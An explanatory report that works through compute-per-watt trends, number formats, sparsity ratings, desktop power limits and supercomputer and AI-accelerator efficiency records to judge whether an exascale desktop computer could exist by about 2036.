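# Computing power per watt and the prospect of an exascale desktop computer

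## What exascale and a desktop power budget mean in numbers

A computer's energy efficiency is the amount of calculation it does per unit of energy. It matters for machines of every size, because somebody has to pay for the electricity and remove the heat that practically all of it becomes. Efficiency has risen enormously since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, so a phone can now do work that once took a roomful of equipment. An exascale computer performs 10^18 (a billion billion) arithmetic operations per second. Machines that fast currently fill at least a large cabinet, and often a hall. Whether an exascale computer could run on a desktop's few hundred watts by about 2036 depends first on how some terms are defined.

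A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that have a fractional part, such as 3.5 × 0.2. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. AI programs spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which chip makers count as two operations.

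Energy comes in joules, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A 500-watt computer therefore consumes 500 joules every second, or half a kilowatt-hour every hour. To get efficiency, divide speed by power:

(FLOP/s) ÷ (J/s) = FLOP/J

"FLOP/s per watt" and "FLOP per joule" are the same quantity, because a watt is one joule per second. A chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 1,000 watts does 10^12 operations per joule. The inverse is the energy per operation, here 10^-12 joules.

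Manufacturers publish peak speeds, which assume that every arithmetic unit on the chip is always busy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, cites estimates that common supercomputing work reaches 5 to 20% of peak and AI training reaches 20 to 70%. A machine with a peak of one exaFLOP/s would therefore train a model at 0.2 to 0.7 exaFLOP/s.

### Number formats

The size of a FLOP depends on the number format. Computers store fractional numbers in a binary version of scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, some for the exponent (how large the number is) and the rest for the mantissa (its digits). FP64, the usual format for scientific simulation, uses 64 bits per number and keeps about 16 decimal digits. FP4 uses four bits, with one for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the mantissa. *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic*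 (2026) lists every value FP4 can represent: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

The table below gives the value of π in each format, to illustrate the loss of precision, and the peak speeds of one Blackwell Ultra, a current AI chip from NVIDIA, the largest maker of such chips. The speeds come from NVIDIA's datasheet for a workstation built around the chip, converted where necessary to count only operations the chip performs.

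| Format | π as stored | Peak speed of one chip (FLOP/s) | Chips for one exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 3.141592653589793 | 1.3 × 10^12 | about 770,000 |
| FP32 | 3.1415927 | 8 × 10^13 | 12,500 |
| FP16 | 3.140625 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 400 |
| FP8 (three mantissa bits) | 3.25 | 5 × 10^15 | 200 |
| FP4 | 3 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 67 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 11,000 on the same chip. Bit count explains only part of this gap. Halving the bits usually doubles the rated speed, but going from FP32 to FP16 raises it thirtyfold because NVIDIA builds special circuits for multiplying matrices and tunes them for the shorter formats. Epoch AI makes the same point about an earlier NVIDIA chip, the H100. FP64 is slow here because NVIDIA made a commercial decision to give this chip very little double-precision circuitry, and chips meant for supercomputers do much better. "Exascale"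 means almost nothing without a number format. It is easiest to reach in FP4, so a desktop would get there first in that format.

FP4 arithmetic is worth counting, even though the format's codes cannot express 5, because each block of values shares a multiplier. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes the MXFP4 variant as using one power-of-two multiplier for each block of 32 values; NVIDIA's variant, NVFP4, uses a finer 8-bit multiplier for each block of 16, plus another for the whole table of numbers. Suppose the largest value in a block is 0.06. With a multiplier of 0.01, the codes from 0 to 6 cover the range from 0 to 0.06 and represent the block tolerably well. If one value in the block is 6 instead, the multiplier has to be 1, and every 0.06 in the block rounds to zero.

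Such outliers are common in the intermediate values a language model computes as it runs, and *SharQ* (2026) treats them as a central obstacle to FP4. The resulting loss of accuracy is modest. In its tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, plain NVFP4 averaged 70.3% on five standard benchmarks, and a repair method raised that to 71.6%, which puts the total loss against FP16 at roughly two to three points. NVIDIA, in *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference*, reports a loss of 1% or less against FP8 on a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. So FP4 operations are useful for running AI models, though they would be useless for forecasting the weather.

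### Dense and sparse ratings

Skipping multiplications by zero is a second source of inflation in datasheet performance figures. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip some of these multiplications if the zeros fall in a fixed pattern, which *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes as at least two zeros in every group of four numbers. The chip stores the other two numbers with their positions and fetches only the matching inputs.

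With weights of 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4 and inputs of 2, 5, 1 and 3, a dense calculation does four multiplications and gets 1.8 + 0 + 0 − 1.2 = 0.6. A sparse calculation skips the two multiplications by zero and gets the same result in half the time. A sparse rating counts the skipped multiplications as well as those performed, so it can be up to twice as high as a dense rating, which counts only operations performed.

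Trained models do not come with half their numbers at zero. Someone has to set them to zero, and the chip then has to turn those zeros into speed, but neither step is reliable. *Mind the Approximation* (2026) measured an image-recognition model pruned to the required pattern and found that it ran slower than the original, at 0.8 times the dense speed on NVIDIA's A100 and 0.5 times on the newer H100. The paper attributes this to the feature suiting the large layers of language models better than the smaller layers of vision models, so this is probably a bad case and not a typical one. *SharQ* found that keeping only the largest intermediate values lost too much accuracy, so it runs a second, dense calculation to restore what the sparse one dropped, which works but reduces the saving.

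NVIDIA advertises the Blackwell Ultra chip at 20 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity; without sparsity, the figure is 15. Its published FP8 and FP16 figures also assume sparsity, so the table above halves them. NVIDIA rates its small desktop machine, the DGX Spark, at one petaFLOP/s, but describes that figure in a footnote as theoretical and dependent on sparsity. A future machine labeled "1 exaFLOP" could easily be rated at half that speed without sparsity.

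### The power budget and the target

Two machines already on sale show the range of power a desktop computer can draw. The DGX Spark, a box 15 centimetres square, has a 240-watt supply, of which 140 watts go to the main chip, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware Overview*. NVIDIA's DGX Station, a deskside tower, draws up to 1,600 watts.

In North America, at least, a wall socket can't supply much more than that. The US electrical code treats any load expected to run for three hours or more as continuous. Electricians must size the circuit for 125% of that load, according to *NEC*, a guide to the rule from the trade magazine EC&M, so a continuous load may use up to 80% of a circuit's rating. An ordinary 15-amp circuit at 120 volts is rated for 1,800 watts and can supply 1,440 continuously; a 20-amp circuit can supply 1,920. The 1,600-watt tower exceeds the 15-amp circuit's limit, and Supermicro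 (2026), which sells a version of it, specifies a 20-amp outlet for North American buyers. Homes on 230 volts can supply more power, so heat and noise are likely to set the limit there before the wiring does.

The central case is 500 watts, about what a gaming computer with one strong graphics card draws under load. It is a judgement about what people would still call a desktop, and no physical law picks it out. The low and high cases are 240 and 1,600 watts. The target follows by division:

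10^18 FLOP/s ÷ 500 J/s = 2 × 10^15 FLOP/J

Each operation may then cost 5 × 10^-16 joules, or half a femtojoule (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules).

| Power budget | Efficiency needed for one exaFLOP/s | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 240 W | 4.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J | 0.24 femtojoules |
| 500 W | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/J | 0.5 femtojoules |
| 1,600 W | 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP/J | 1.6 femtojoules |

These figures apply to the whole machine, including memory, fans, storage and losses in the power supply. If the chip's share of the budget were the same as in the DGX Spark, a 500-watt computer would leave about 290 watts for the chip, which would then need 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/J. The DGX Station delivers 15 dense petaFLOP/s in FP4 on 1,600 watts, or 9.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. The central target is about 210 times higher. It would still allow each operation about 170,000 times the energy of the Landauer limit, the least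 heat that erasing a single bit can release at room temperature, so that limit is not the immediate obstacle.

### How a chip spends energy

Nearly all digital chips use a transistor technology called CMOS. Its building block is the logic gate, a small group of transistors whose output is either at the supply voltage (a 1) or at zero (a 0). The output wire and the inputs of the next gates store electric charge, and the amount they store per volt is their capacitance, C. The gate writes a 1 by charging them from the power supply and a 0 by draining the charge to ground. Each cycle of charging and draining turns C × V² of energy into heat, where V is the supply voltage. A gate whose output doesn't change uses almost no energy. Because the energy depends on the square of the voltage, halving the voltage cuts the energy to a quarter.

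The target of half a femtojoule is enough energy to charge a capacitance of one femtofarad once at 0.7 volts, a typical supply voltage for a modern chip. Roughly five micrometres of on-chip wire has that capacitance. Even a 4-bit multiplication and the addition after it involve many gates and much more wire than that.

For about three decades, designers got lower CV² almost automatically. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the effects of shrinking every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, k. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) goes through the arithmetic with the typical value of k = 1.4. Capacitance falls by a factor of k and voltage squared by k², so the energy of each switch falls by k³, or about 2.7 times. Twice as many gates fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often. These increases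 offset the energy saving, so the power per square millimetre does not change. Under this rule, known as Dennard scaling, each new generation of chips could be denser and faster and run no hotter for its size. Real processors did run hotter, primarily because designers raised clock speeds faster than the rule assumes.

Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s because transistors leaked current. A transistor that is switched off holds electrons back with a barrier, but some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross it. Lower supply voltages require lower barriers, and leakage current rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the barrier is lowered. Leakage was negligible when barriers were near 800 millivolts. By the chip generation labelled 90 nanometres, it accounted for a noticeable share of total power, and supply voltages nearly stopped falling.

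When voltage stays constant, a k = 1.4 shrink reduces switching energy by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2.7 under Dennard scaling. Closing a 210-fold gap therefore takes sixteen generations instead of between five and six. An exascale desktop by 2036 has to get most of its improvement from something other than smaller transistors.

### Why forecasters ask

The prospect of an exascale desktop matters to people who forecast AI and its regulation because many plans for overseeing AI depend on finding the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), calls computing power "detectable" because large-scale development needs large clusters and data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would monitor any cluster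 larger than 16 H100s. Epoch AI puts each H100 at 990 teraFLOP/s in FP16, so an exascale desktop in that format would equal about 1,000 of them while drawing less power than a hair dryer. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that oversight through hardware would likely become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. One possible response is to track every chip from the factory onwards, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends partly because better efficiency makes small installations harder to spot by their power use.

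Barnett's worry does not require an exascale desktop, though. Fitting 10^18 FLOP/s into 500 watts depends on FLOP/J and number formats, but capable AI may need far less computation than that, especially if the machine only has to run the model and not train it (produce it from data). Barnett estimates that a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the type of chip discussed above) to train and a few to run. Supermicro already advertises its 1,600-watt tower, which has 1.5% of an exaFLOP/s, for running models of up to a trillion parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training). The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability is also falling, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to the estimates Barnett collects. Even at the slowest of those rates, two years of better algorithms would do more for capable AI on a desktop than a fivefold gain in chip efficiency.

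## The efficiency record from early computers to exascale supercomputers

### Koomey's law

Computers became more efficient at a steady rate for half a century. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) measured that rate in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, and the trend is now called Koomey's law. Their sample runs from ENIAC, announced in February 1946, through mainframes and hobbyist kits to the PCs and servers of 2009. For each machine, they divided the number of computations it could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. Most of the performance figures came from a historical survey by the economist William Nordhaus. For power they used measurements, including Koomey's own readings from a collector's Altair 8800, Apple II and Osborne 1.

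Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years between 1946 and 2009. In the vacuum-tube era, they doubled every 1.35 years. Hot tubes failed often, so designers had a reason to cut power, and the smaller tubes and lower currents that made a machine faster also made it more efficient. Around 1960, when tube and transistor computers were both on sale, the most and least efficient machines differed by a factor of about 100. Progress then slowed for a while, but from 1975 onwards the efficiency of PCs doubled every 1.52 years.

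A "computation" in this study is a general unit of work rather than a FLOP in a fixed number format, so the study is good evidence for the rate of improvement but not for the FLOP/J of any particular machine. Computers from the same year also differ in efficiency by a factor of two or three. This variation hardly affects the sixty-year trend, because the total gain is so large, but it makes short stretches of the record hard to interpret.

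Efficiency grew more slowly after 2000 than the long-run average suggests. Koomey (2015), in *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"*, put the doubling time after 2000 at 2.7 years. Koomey (2016), in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, reexamined the 2011 data and found practically the same result, 2.6 years. Data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 match that trend almost exactly. For servers, Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD reported a slightly longer doubling time in Electronic Design, 2.9 years between 2009 and 2016. Over a decade, efficiency grows 83-fold if it doubles every 1.57 years, but 13-fold if it doubles every 2.7 years.

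Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which is roughly consistent with the arithmetic. If a new generation of transistors arrives every two years, the 2.7-fold energy saving per generation under Dennard scaling doubles efficiency every 1.4 years, and the 1.4-fold saving since then doubles it every four years. The observed doubling time of 2.6 or 2.7 years lies between the two, so better chip design must have made up part of the loss. Koomey dates the break to about 2000, some years before the usual date for the end of Dennard scaling, but judging by the AMD data, the slower pace persisted well after both dates.

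Koomey and Naffziger argue that efficiency at full load is the wrong measure for most computers. A laptop runs at full load perhaps 1 or 2% of the time, and by their estimate the efficiency of AMD's laptop chips in typical use doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. This helps battery life but not an exascale desktop performing 10^18 operations per second, because the gain came largely from drawing less power while idle.

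### How supercomputers are measured

The record for supercomputers is cleaner because their owners run the same test in the same number format. Since 1993, the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest machines twice a year by their speed on High Performance Linpack, or HPL. The program uses a large table of random numbers to set up n equations in n unknowns, then solves them in FP64. It first splits the table into two triangular ones, which takes nearly all the time, and then works backwards through the triangles to find the unknowns one by one. Solving the equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the machine's speed is that number divided by the running time.

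A companion list, the Green500, has ranked machines since 2007 by HPL speed per watt, measured in gigaFLOP/s per watt (10^9 FLOP/J). *Trends in Energy-Efficient Computing*, by Subramaniam, Saunders and colleagues, describes the list's early measurement rules. Operators had to sample the power at least once a second, for at least a fifth of the main phase of the calculation. A short measurement had to avoid the final tenth, when falling power would make the machine look more efficient than it was.

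These speeds are measured, so they are more trustworthy than the peak figures on a datasheet, but HPL is an easy test. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the TOP500, reaches about 80% of its theoretical peak on it, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Many scientific programs behave more like HPCG, a test whose equations consist mostly of zeros and which depends on fetching data from memory. LineShine reaches 0.022 exaFLOP/s on HPCG, compared with 2.198 on HPL.

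### The 20-megawatt target

In 2008 Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, became the first computer to pass one petaFLOP/s on HPL. It scored 1.026 petaFLOP/s and drew 2.345 megawatts, an efficiency of 0.44 gigaFLOP/s per watt. A thousand Roadrunners would have delivered an exaFLOP/s and used 2.3 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted an exascale machine by 2015 that would use no more than 20 megawatts, a limit set because of the cost of electricity. *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's computing centre (OLCF), puts the cost of running a 600-megawatt machine at over $600 million a year, or about $1 million per megawatt. To meet the target, engineers had seven years to reach 50 gigaFLOP/s per watt, 114 times Roadrunner's efficiency.

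DARPA commissioned a study of whether this was possible, led by Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame. His team sketched an aggressive design based on technology it expected in 2013, with 166 million simple processor cores in 583 cabinets, that needed 67 megawatts. That agrees with Kogge's recollection, in OLCF's *The Road to Exascale* (2021), that the best forecast for 2015 was over three times the goal. Al Geist, a senior technologist at Oak Ridge who worked on several of the exascale studies, remembers a figure of more than 150 megawatts. He describes serious concern in 2009 that exascale systems might not be possible at all.

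Subramaniam and colleagues were no more hopeful in 2013. They averaged the efficiency of the five most efficient machines on each of eight Green500 lists, from June 2009 to November 2012, and fitted a straight line to the averages. Extending the line gave 5.78 gigaFLOP/s per watt in 2018 and 6.93 in 2020. The target was 7.2 times the 2020 figure. An exascale machine running at 6.93 gigaFLOP/s per watt would have drawn 144 megawatts.

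Frontier, at Oak Ridge, passed one exaFLOP/s in May 2022. *Exascale Reflections* (Kothe, 2023) gives its first score as 1.1 exaFLOP/s, from more than 9,000 nodes with one CPU and four GPUs each. Kogge revisited his forecasts with Bill Dally of NVIDIA in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022), which lists Frontier's measured efficiency as 52.2 gigaFLOP/s per watt. At that efficiency, the whole machine drew about 21 megawatts, or 19 per exaFLOP/s, which met the efficiency target seven years late.

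The table lists the leading machines over time. The 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), with efficiency calculated by dividing performance by power.

| Machine | Year of figure | HPL speed (FLOP/s) | Power | GigaFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1.03 × 10^15 | 2.3 MW | 0.44 |
| Titan | 2012 | 1.76 × 10^16 | 8.2 MW | 2.1 |
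| Summit | 2018 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 9.8 MW | 14.7 |
| Frontier | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 21 MW | 52.2 |
| Aurora | 2026 | 1.01 × 10^18 | 38.7 MW | 26 |
| El Capitan | 2026 | 1.81 × 10^18 | 29.7 MW | 61 |
| JUPITER Booster | 2026 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 15.8 MW | 63 |
| LineShine | 2026 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 42.2 MW | 52 |

Kogge's team was slightly optimistic. Its design called for 14.9 gigaFLOP/s per watt in 2015, and Summit, also at Oak Ridge, reached that efficiency in 2018. Kogge and Dally point out that a Summit scaled up 6.7 times would have been an exascale machine drawing about 67 megawatts, the same power the design specified. The team was right that 20 megawatts was out of reach by 2015.

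The Green500 forecast, by contrast, was far too low. Summit, which was built for speed rather than efficiency, achieved more than twice the efficiency that Subramaniam and colleagues had projected for the five greenest machines of 2018. They had extended a straight line, which adds the same amount every six months, whereas efficiency had been growing exponentially. The line fitted the data very well because exponential growth looks almost straight over three and a half years.

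Koomey's law would also have given the wrong figure for Frontier. The most efficient supercomputer of November 2012 delivered 2.5 gigaFLOP/s per watt, and doubling that every 1.57 years gives about 165 by mid-2022, three times what Frontier achieved. The actual doubling time over that period was 2.2 years. In *Evolution of computing energy efficiency*, Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) found nearly the same rate in a much larger sample, with the maximum efficiency of supercomputers doubling every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. According to their university, the University of Granada, the sample included 9,682 machines from thirty TOP500 lists.

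Supercomputers beat the 2.7-year pace of ordinary processors mostly by switching to GPUs, which Kogge and Dally count among the developments the 2008 study missed. The study's design spread the work over a huge number of small processors, and the network joining them used a lot of power. Frontier has fewer, larger nodes and needs fewer connections. The US Department of Energy also paid six companies more than $300 million over eight years to make chips more efficient and reliable. Geist had expected exascale to need exotic technology but concluded afterwards that it had taken "very incremental steps".

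Frontier improved on Roadrunner a thousandfold in arithmetic speed, but by less in memory. Relative to arithmetic speed, the memory capacity of the leading machines has fallen by a factor of more than ten since 2008, and memory bandwidth by more than three. Kogge and Dally conclude that Frontier met the exascale goals for programs dominated by arithmetic but missed them for programs that depend on memory. Some of the efficiency gain came from building machines that are better at HPL than at other work.

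### The plateau since 2024

The efficiency record has hardly moved for two years. In November 2024, TOP500 ranked the German system JEDI first on the Green500 with 72.73 gigaFLOP/s per watt. A year later, KAIROS in Toulouse led with 73.28, an improvement of less than 1% (TOP500, 2025). KAIROS kept its place in June 2026. It also leads the November 2026 list, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), and Tom's Hardware reports that the ten most efficient machines have all kept their positions since June. At the rate Prieto and colleagues found, the record would have reached about 133 gigaFLOP/s per watt by now.

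The flattening may have begun earlier. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) tracks the efficiency of the Green500 leader, which rose from 4.5 gigaFLOP/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 in 2023, doubling every 2.6 years. The paper finds no significant improvement in the last lists it covers. KAIROS is only 12% more efficient than the 2023 leader.

Even the last small gain probably didn't come from better technology. JEDI and KAIROS have the same design and use the same chip, NVIDIA's GH200. KAIROS is about two-thirds the size, and TOP500 notes that smaller machines tend to score slightly higher than larger ones of the same design. The figure of 73.28 gigaFLOP/s per watt may also be a little high. TOP500 lists KAIROS at 3.05 petaFLOP/s and 46 kilowatts, which works out to only 66 gigaFLOP/s per watt. The efficiency figure most likely comes from a separate run, with the machine tuned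 to save power rather than for speed.

One cause of the plateau is that chipmakers have lost interest in FP64. Every system in June's top ten (TOP500, 2026) uses the GH200, its close relative the H100, or AMD's MI300A. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell Ultra would do far worse. The DGX Station built around it offers at most 0.8 gigaFLOP/s per watt in FP64, less than half of Titan's measured efficiency in 2012. NVIDIA's customers want AI arithmetic, and FP64 circuitry takes up chip space that could be used for it.

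AMD has kept more FP64 in its chips, but the balance between FP64 and lower precision is similar. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge with more than 4,000 of AMD's MI355X chips, can do 317 petaFLOP/s in FP64 and 40 exaFLOP/s in FP4, a ratio of 126 to one, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Lux entered the TOP500 in November at number 14 but did not make the Green500's top ten. Either it is less efficient than those machines or its owners have not submitted a power measurement.

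The other cause is a shortage of new machines that could break the record. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) reports 45 new systems on the November 2025 list, and TOP500 (2026) reports 27 a year later, the fewest in the list's history. According to ITPro, TOP500's organisers attribute this to the AI boom, not to a slowdown in technology. AI companies are buying up the chips and memory, and they rarely submit their own data centres for ranking.

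The plateau is therefore better evidence of what companies are willing to sell than of how efficient FP64 hardware could become, since few engineers are trying to improve it. If most buyers of advanced chips have no use for FP64, progress looks unlikely to return to its old pace soon, although one well-designed chip for scientific computing could raise the record in a single list.

### An exaFLOP/s of FP64 on a desk

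At the efficiency of KAIROS, an FP64 exaFLOP/s takes

10^18 FLOP/s ÷ (73.28 × 10^9 FLOP/J) = 13.6 million watts

A 500-watt desktop would have to be about 27,000 times as efficient, which is nearly 15 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at each historical rate, along with the times for the smaller and larger power budgets.

| Power budget | Improvement needed | Doublings | Years at 1.57 per doubling | Years at 2.29 | Years at 2.7 |
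|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 W | 57,000 times | 15.8 | 25 | 36 | 43 |
| 500 W | 27,000 times | 14.7 | 23 | 34 | 40 |
| 1,600 W | 8,500 times | 13.1 | 21 | 30 | 35 |

None of the recorded rates of improvement would produce a 500-watt exascale computer anywhere near 2036. Meeting that date would require efficiency to double every eight months for ten years, more than twice as fast as the best-known rate for Koomey's law. If it doubled every 2.7 years instead, an FP64 exascale machine in 2036 would still draw about a megawatt.

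The longer forecasts in the table are probably too optimistic, because they assume that the doublings continue for decades. Kogge and Dally estimate that an FP64 arithmetic unit used about 10 picojoules (10^-11 joules) per operation in 2022 and might fall to 2 or 3 by 2036. An exaFLOP/s would then need two to three megawatts for arithmetic, not counting memory or networking, which is 4,000 to 6,000 times the 500-watt budget. They expect little help from smaller transistors, since the wires on a chip are no longer shrinking much, or from stacking circuits in layers, which saves space but little energy.

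Such forecasts have been wrong in the past. Before Frontier was built, The Next Platform guessed in *The Supercomputing Efficiency Curve Bends In The Right Direction* that an exascale machine made only of ordinary processors, with no GPUs, would need around 80 megawatts. LineShine is such a machine and uses 19 megawatts per exaFLOP/s, so the forecast was off by a factor of four. But an FP64 exascale desktop would require a forecast to be off by a factor of thousands.

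### The petascale precedent

A comparison of petaFLOP/s machines is more encouraging. In 2008, one filled a room and drew over two megawatts. Seventeen years later, NVIDIA was selling the 240-watt DGX Spark with the same rating. If exascale machines shrink on the same schedule, a desktop version of Frontier should arrive in about 2039, or a little sooner if a larger box is acceptable.

The two petaFLOP/s figures are very different, though, because Roadrunner's was a measured speed in FP64 and the Spark's is a peak in FP4 that assumes sparsity. An FP64 petaFLOP/s still takes about 14 kilowatts at the efficiency of KAIROS, which is more than most homes could supply and 57 times what the Spark can draw.

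Power per petaFLOP/s fell by a factor of about 9,500 between Roadrunner and the Spark. In the Green500 record, FP64 efficiency improved by a factor of about 170 from Roadrunner to KAIROS. The remaining factor of 57 comes from changing what counts as a FLOP. Sparsity accounts for up to a factor of two of this, and the rest comes from the shorter number format, the circuits specialised for it, and the gap between peak and measured speed.

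Repeating the feat at exascale would be harder. Frontier needed 19 megawatts for its exaFLOP/s, eight times what Roadrunner needed for its petaFLOP/s, because the leading supercomputers have come to use more electricity even as their efficiency has improved. Delivering an exaFLOP/s from a 240-watt box would require cutting Frontier's power use by a factor of 80,000, and even the 500-watt budget would require a factor of 38,000. Changing the number format would also help less, because going from FP64 to FP4 already cut the bits in each number by a factor of 16, which leaves at most a factor of four.

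If an exascale desktop's speed is counted in FP4 operations, the remaining gain has to come from more efficient FP4 arithmetic. FP4 efficiency would have to rise 210-fold, far less than FP64 would require. This rise amounts to a little under eight doublings, which would take 21 years at the pace of ordinary processors since 2000, or 12 years at the pace Koomey and colleagues first measured.

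## How fast AI chips have improved per watt and why

### Three estimates of the trend

An exascale desktop needs a 210-fold gain in FP4 efficiency, most of which would have to come from accelerators, chips specialised for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Three estimates of how fast accelerators improve per watt range from 26% to 40% a year.

The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). Epoch AI collected datasheets for 43 accelerators common in machine-learning research since 2010, divided each chip's peak FP32 speed by its thermal design power, and fitted an exponential trend. Thermal design power is the amount of heat a manufacturer tells customers to plan to remove. It is a fair guide to the power a chip draws when running nonstop, though it is not measured in use. Efficiency doubled every 3.0 years (90% range 2.7 to 3.3). For graphics chips in general,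 it doubled every 2.7 years, the same as Koomey's doubling time for ordinary processors after 2000.

A year later, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of the best chips doubled every two years. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured whole installations, dividing peak FP16 speed by the power of the entire data centre, including cooling. Across 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they started up, between 2019 and early 2025, efficiency rose 34% a year.

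| Estimate | Sample | Format | Power counted | Growth per year | Doubling time | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2023) | 43 accelerators | FP32 | Chip | 1.26 times | 3.0 years | 10 times |
| Pilz and colleagues | 57 AI supercomputers | FP16 | Data centre | 1.34 times | 2.4 years | 19 times |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Leading accelerators | FP16 for the chips quoted | Chip | 1.40 times | 2 years | 29 times |

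Number format probably explains most of the spread. Since about 2017 NVIDIA has focused on tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices, which the FP32 trend leaves out. The trend also doesn't include the speedup from changing format on the same chip. Epoch AI found that moving from ordinary FP32 to FP16 on tensor cores raised speed about 8 times on average, and moving to 4-bit integers raised it about 18 times. It equates such gains to three to nine years of normal progress.

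The choice of chips matters too, because a trend through the leading chips can be steeper than one through all the chips researchers bought. Counting the whole data centre makes less difference; Pilz and colleagues estimate improvements in cooling and power conversion at under 5% a year and attribute nearly all of the gain to new chips. Many owners don't publish their power use, so Pilz and colleagues often estimate it from the number and type of chips. Their 90% range of 1.25 to 1.43 includes both of Epoch AI's figures, so the three estimates may not disagree.

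Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still estimates that chip efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a dataset of more than 180 accelerators, was updated in November 2026 but includes no new efficiency trend. The November dashboard, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, tracks performance per dollar, which has grown 49% a year since 2023 but depends on prices as well as technology.

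At these rates, a 210-fold gain would take between 16 and 23 years.

### H100 and Rubin in the same formats

NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, performs 990 teraFLOP/s in FP16 at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J. Rubin, two generations later, went into full production in 2026, and NVIDIA rates it at 4 petaFLOP/s in dense FP16.

Rubin's power use depends on a software setting. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes two default settings for the same chip, 1,800 and 2,300 watts, which supply-chain rumours had treated as two products. The higher setting raises a rack's power by 20% but its speed by much less, so NVIDIA recommends the lower one for efficiency and assumes it in its own comparisons. *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, in Tom's Hardware, also reports the rise to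 2,300 watts. The rated speeds probably belong to the higher setting, because they assume a clock speed that the chip may not sustain on 1,800 watts. If so, the 1,800-watt column below slightly overstates the chip's speed per watt.

| Format (dense) | H100, 700 W | Rubin, 1,800 W | Rubin, 2,300 W | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, without tensor cores | 9.4 × 10^10 FLOP/J | 7.2 × 10^10 | 5.7 × 10^10 | 0.6 to 0.8 times |
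| FP16 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| 8-bit integers | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^11 | about 0.04 to 0.05 times |
| FP8 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 2.7 to 3.4 times |
| FP4 | not supported | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^13 | – |

FP16 efficiency rose 5 to 12% a year over the four years from the H100 to Rubin. If it had followed a trend of 40% a year, it would now be 5.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, more than twice Rubin's efficiency. Rubin is no more efficient in FP16 than Meta's MTIA chip, which Epoch AI listed at 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J in 2024.

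Chip design has stalled less than this suggests, because NVIDIA has devoted chip area to narrower number formats. Chu and colleagues attribute Rubin's 3.5-fold gain in FP4 speed over the first Blackwell chips to three changes: Rubin has 224 processing blocks instead of 160, its clock speed is 25% higher, and each block's tensor core is twice as wide. NVIDIA doubled the width only for FP4 and FP8, so FP16 speed rose just 1.6-fold. The most extreme case is 8-bit integers, where Rubin is at least twenty times less efficient than the H100 because NVIDIA has nearly dropped the format in favour of FP8, which uses the same number of bits. The decline reflects what NVIDIA's customers use far more than the state of the technology.

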